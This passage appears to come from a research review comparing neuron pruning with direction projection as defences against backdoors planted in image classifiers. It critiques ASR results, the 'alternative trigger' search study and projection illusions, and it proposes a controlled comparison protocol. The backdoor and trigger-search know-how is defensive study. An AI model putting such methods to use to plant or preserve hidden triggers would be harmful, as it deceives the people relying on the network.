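For a simple fixed patch, the ASR after pruning ranges from 1% to 72%, depending on the method. A defender would have concluded that pruning works on this backdoor if they had used only ANP, and that it fails if they had used only Fine-Pruning. RNP succeeded on Adap-Blend, but it reduced clean accuracy from 92.7% to 78.6%.

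Results for a single method also vary. RNP reduced BadNets' ASR to 0.20% in its developers' tests but only to 13.8% here, perhaps because the two groups trained their networks differently. CLP reduced WaNet's ASR to 2.1% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 99.8% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

All four methods removed the WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors, whose triggers change from image to image, but some failed to remove the fixed-patch backdoor. A backdoor whose trigger varies may therefore not need many neurons. Xu and colleagues suggest that an attack that barely changes the image has to rely on more influential features inside the network, which makes its neurons easier to find.

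Given this spread, comparing projection with one pruning method reveals little about the network.

### When pruning fails and projection succeeds

Vision transformers seem to be the clearest case of projection working where pruning does not. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* claims, based on BackdoorBench results, that defences that do well on convolutional networks do significantly worse on transformers. In the same study, removing one direction from transformers downloaded from BackdoorBench cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%.

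Some direct attempts at pruning transformers suggest the same thing. In *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024), pruning the layer that turns image patches into tokens reduced clean accuracy faster than it reduced the attack success rate. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) learns which embedding dimensions to suppress in each block of a ViT-B/16. The paper tests this on three attacks on a traffic-sign dataset and describes the work as preliminary. It also drops the penalty that normally keeps the number of pruned units small, because transformers can tolerate heavy pruning. Without that penalty, even a successful mask would not show that the backdoor occupied only a few dimensions.

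The geometry plausibly explains the disagreement, since there is no strong reason to expect a feature to line up with a single coordinate of the residual stream. If the backdoor direction resembles the random one in the 512-neuron example, pruning enough neurons to remove half of its squared length also removes about 12% of an average clean feature, while projection removes almost none. A real backdoor direction could be more concentrated than this, and measuring its participation ratio would show whether it is.

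The difference also has simpler explanations. The most important is that Karayalçin and colleagues knew the trigger, while pruning defences usually do not require that knowledge. Knowing the trigger is reasonable in a study of how backdoors work, but it gives projection a large advantage in a comparison with pruning.

Knowing the trigger makes other repairs work well too. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* fine-tuned convolutional networks on triggered images with the correct labels, without pruning or projection. The ASR of the original trigger fell close to chance for BadNets, Blended and WaNet, with little loss of clean accuracy. The low ASR after projection in the transformers could therefore be due as much to knowing the trigger as to the shape of the backdoor.

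The methods also edited different parts of the network. Weight orthogonalisation covered every layer, while Fine-Pruning usually edits just one, and later layers may rebuild what it removes. Other pruning methods, including ANP and CLP, work across the whole network, so this difference does not apply equally to all pruning methods.

Pruning is more likely to remove a backdoor when it targets a transformer's MLP neurons than when it targets dimensions of the residual stream. A test that prunes only residual stream dimensions could therefore fail even if a handful of MLP neurons respond to the trigger.

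BackdoorBench makes it practical to tell these explanations apart. Wu and colleagues ran 11,492 combinations of attack and defence on four kinds of network, and their code and many of their trained networks are public. A researcher could take the transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues edited, rank the neurons by TAC using the same triggered images, and prune in the same layers. If pruning still failed, the choice of axes would be a much more convincing explanation.

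### When the trigger stops working but a search succeeds

A repair can also appear to work when a defender tests the original trigger, but fail when someone searches for other inputs that move activations the same way. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, by Abad, Franch and colleagues, reports this pattern and concludes that many defences leave the backdoor in place.

The researchers planted four kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks and estimated a backdoor direction from the 512 features that feed the final classifier. They first tested whether this direction could produce the attacker's label by moving the features of 100 CIFAR-10 images along it, without changing the images, in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. The average probability of the attacker's label rose from about 7% to about 90% when the features moved 60% as far as the trigger moves them, and to nearly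 100% when they moved the full distance.

The meaning of this result depends on which path the features followed, and the paper's formula and text describe different paths. The formula moves every image's features along the same average direction, so the result would show that this direction is enough to produce the label. The text describes a path from each image's clean features to its own triggered features. That path ends at the triggered activation, so the result there confirms only that the trigger works.

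Even the first version does not show that the direction is specific to the backdoor. In any classifier, clean or backdoored, moving the last layer's features far enough towards one label's output weights will produce that label. A comparison with a clean network, or with directions for the other nine labels, would show whether the backdoor direction is unusual.

The main experiment searches for "alternative triggers". Starting from a clean image, the search makes small changes to the pixels that raise the probability of the attacker's label and move the features along the backdoor direction. In the main tests, no colour value could change by more than 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. Before any repair, the search succeeded on 92% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network and attack.

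The researchers then repeated the search on repaired networks. Much like ANP, the 2024 defence BAN looks for small changes to neurons' weights that make a network err, but it then fine-tunes the network to withstand those changes instead of pruning the neurons. NAD fine-tunes a network to match the internal attention maps of a clean "teacher", which in this study was a network trained on unpoisoned data. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

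| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Guided search after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Guided search after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

After BAN, the original trigger worked barely more often than chance in three of the four networks, but the guided search still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. Abad and colleagues take this as evidence that the repairs break the link between one trigger and the label while leaving a larger backdoor region in the activations.

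The experiment lacks the control needed to support this conclusion. Ordinary neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, so a search might find changes that produce the attacker's label even in a network that never had a backdoor. The researchers tested clean networks only with the original triggers, which produced the attacker's label about as often as expected by chance. They did not run the guided search on a clean network at any limit.

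Several of the study's results suggest that ordinary vulnerability explains much of the search's success. When the researchers searched for the attacker's label without using the backdoor direction, changing each colour value by at most 8, they succeeded on 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for BadNets, Blended and WaNet in ResNet-18. For Input-Aware, they succeeded on 22% at that limit and 94% at a limit of 32.

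The guided search also was not consistently more successful where the backdoor was stronger. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the WaNet trigger worked on only 60% of images, but the search worked on all of them. Among the Tiny ImageNet ResNet-18 networks, the search did worst on the two with the most effective triggers, succeeding 89% of the time on BadNets and 63% on Input-Aware. If the search mainly exploited the backdoor, one would expect it to do better where the backdoor was stronger.

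Fine-tuning on images with the original trigger and the correct labels usually disabled that trigger. After the same fine-tuning with alternative triggers on CIFAR-10, the alternative triggers still worked on 96% to 99% of images for BadNets, WaNet and Blended. Abad and colleagues attribute this to the size of the backdoor region. It might also happen if the alternative triggers exploited a general weakness that a few rounds of fine-tuning could not fix.

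The guided search moved the features further along the backdoor direction than the unguided one. But the researchers measured this in the last layer before the classifier, where any change that produces the attacker's label has to increase that label's score. Such a change is therefore likely to move the features somewhat along the backdoor direction, even if it produces the label through a mechanism unrelated to the backdoor.

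The vision-transformer study shows why an earlier layer is more informative. In its CIFAR-100 model with BadNets, the adversarial changes that produced the attacker's label did not use the backdoor direction at layer 6. By layer 11, their average cosine similarity with that direction had risen to 0.29, compared with −0.02 for other adversarial changes. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute most of this increase to the label itself. But for WaNet and BPP, the similarity was already high in the middle layers, so adversarial searches probably exploit some backdoors.

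Three further searches would make the result after BAN much easier to interpret, all with the same limit on pixel changes:

1. Search for the same label in a clean network of the same design.
2. Apply BAN to that clean network and search again, because the repair itself may change how easy the network is to fool.
3. In the repaired backdoored network, search for each of the other labels.

If the search also succeeded on 80% of images in the clean network, we could learn almost nothing about the backdoor from the result after BAN. If it succeeded on 20%, the result would be strong evidence that the backdoor survived. The limit also matters a great deal, but the tables for BAN and NAD do not specify it. The main tests used 32 and the appendix gives a default of 8, so these results are hard to compare with those from before the repair.

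The study also does not show whether projection would have done any better, because it did not remove the backdoor direction from the repaired networks and search for triggers again. If alternative triggers use that direction, removing it should make them much less effective and affect ordinary adversarial examples less. The experiment gives good reason not to judge a repair by one trigger alone, but it does not show that BAN failed because it worked on neurons.

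### When projection works for the wrong reason

A fall in the attack success rate (ASR) after projection does not prove that the backdoor used the removed direction. The edit may have stopped the network from predicting the attacker's class altogether, as seems to have happened with one of the TrojanNN transformers. It may also have created a new signal that happens to cancel the backdoor.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a closely related problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). They studied activation patching along a direction, which copies the component along that direction from one input's activation into another's. This can change the output even if the network does not normally use the direction. It happens when the direction has one part that varies with the feature but does not affect the output, and another that affects the output but does not normally vary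 with the feature. Patching makes the second part vary with the first, which activates a previously inactive route to the output.

The same thing can happen with projection. Suppose a trigger shifts three neurons by (10, 0, 6). Later layers give no weight to the first neuron and add the other two to the attacker's lead. The trigger therefore adds 6 to the lead, all of it through the third neuron, and the attack succeeds if the trigger adds more than 5.

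Now a defender projects out the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which does not involve the third neuron. The shift becomes (5, −5, 6), its contribution falls to 1, and the attack fails. The projection has left the backdoor's signal unchanged and shifted the second neuron, which the trigger never moved, by −5. If the first two neurons are near zero on clean images, clean accuracy will hardly change, so the repair will look precise and successful.

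The mistake becomes clear when only the part of the direction that later layers can use is removed, which in this example is the second neuron. Setting that neuron to zero leaves the shift at (10, 0, 6), and the attack still works. In a real layer, the next weight matrix determines which parts of a direction the network can use.

A direction calculated as the average shift the trigger causes is less prone to this problem. In this example, the average shift is (10, 0, 6), which has no weight on the second neuron, and projecting it out restores the clean activation exactly. The risk is greater for a direction that a defender found by searching for whatever lowers the ASR, or for a probe's direction, which may include neurons the trigger does not move. The problem also returns if the defender estimates a direction at one layer and removes it at all the others, where the trigger may move the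 activations differently.

In a 2024 reply to the paper, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that its definition of an illusion also covers good explanations. They attributed the examples it found in real models to how the researchers trained and evaluated their directions. A feature spread across many neurons will usually include some that later layers ignore, and this alone does not make its direction misleading.

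Removing only the part of a direction that later layers read still shows whether the backdoor uses any of that direction. Suppose a backdoor shifts two neurons by (8, 6), and later layers read only the second. The backdoor direction is (0.8, 0.6), so 64% of its squared length lies on the first neuron, which has no effect. Zeroing the second neuron alone stops the attack, which confirms that the direction includes a part the backdoor uses.

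### A fair comparison

A fair comparison would give both methods the same information and the same parts of the network to edit:

1. Choose a backdoored network and a layer. If one method edits several layers, let the other edit them too.
2. Give both methods the same pairs of clean and triggered images, and keep a separate set for testing. In a second round, give neither method the trigger and let both use the same clean images.
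3. In the round with the trigger, rank the neurons by TAC and remove the top $k$. Separately, rank directions by how much of the squared trigger shift lies along them, as in the top-$k$ projection test, and remove the top $k$.
4. Repeat step 3 for several values of $k$, and compare the results with those of removing $k$ random neurons and $k$ random directions.
5. Report the ASR, clean accuracy and recovered accuracy at every $k$, along with accuracy on clean images from the attacker's class.

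For a fair comparison, pruning and projection should replace what they remove in the same way. Pruning normally sets a neuron to zero, but a neuron that follows a ReLU may average 5 on clean images, so zeroing it disturbs every input even if it carries little information. Setting both neurons and directions to their average values on clean images keeps this effect out of the comparison.

Projection has a built-in advantage if the only measure is how much of the trigger shift remains. Let $M$ be the second-moment matrix of the shifts, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ in decreasing order. For any set $S$ of $k$ neurons,

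$$\sum_{i\in S} M_{ii} \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{k}\lambda_j.$$

The left side is how much of the squared shift pruning those neurons removes, and the right side is how much projecting out the top $k$ directions removes. The neuron axes are one possible set of perpendicular directions, and the eigenvectors are the set that removes the most. So projection always removes at least as much as pruning on the inputs used to estimate the directions, even if the backdoor is in only five neurons.

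The size of the difference between pruning and projection is more informative than its existence. If removing five neurons works nearly as well as removing five directions, the neuron axes are a good description of the backdoor. Projection also requires estimating many more numbers. In a layer of 512 neurons, pruning five only requires choosing which ones to remove, while five directions contain 2,560 weights, so testing on held-out images matters more for projection.

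A further control tests whether neuron axes matter. The defender rotates the layer's coordinates at random, calculates TAC for each new axis, and removes the $k$ axes with the highest scores. If removing real neurons works much better than removing these random axes, the backdoor is aligned with neurons. If it works no better, a neuron-by-neuron search has no advantage in that layer.

The table shows the expected results of pruning and projection in a layer of 512 neurons when both methods are given the trigger. The first column assumes five neurons that respond in a different combination for each input. The second assumes one direction spread evenly over all the neurons, and the third assumes shifts that are spread over 92 directions and share only a small component.

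| Measurement | A few neurons | One direction, many neurons | Many directions, many neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons to prune before the ASR falls | About 5 | About half the layer | About half the layer |
| ASR after removing the average direction | Still high | Low | Still high |
| Directions to remove before the ASR falls | About 5 | 1 | Dozens |
| Clean accuracy once the ASR falls | High for both methods | Low after pruning, high after projection | Low after pruning, some loss after projection |
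| Recovered accuracy once the ASR falls | High for both methods | Low after pruning, high after projection | Low after pruning, some loss after projection |
| Random axes compared with real neurons | Much worse | As good or better | About the same |

These predictions assume that later layers use every part of the shift about equally. They also assume that the trigger hides little of the image, since no repair can recover information that the image no longer contains. A network may fall between two columns, for example if five neurons carry half of the shift and hundreds carry the rest.

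If the attack success rate (ASR) stays high even after the defender removes every direction with a measurable trigger shift at the chosen layer, the signal is reaching the output by another route, such as a connection that skips the layer or a token the defender did not edit. The defender would then need to repeat the comparison elsewhere in the network, because neither pruning nor projection can remove a signal that does not pass through the edited location.
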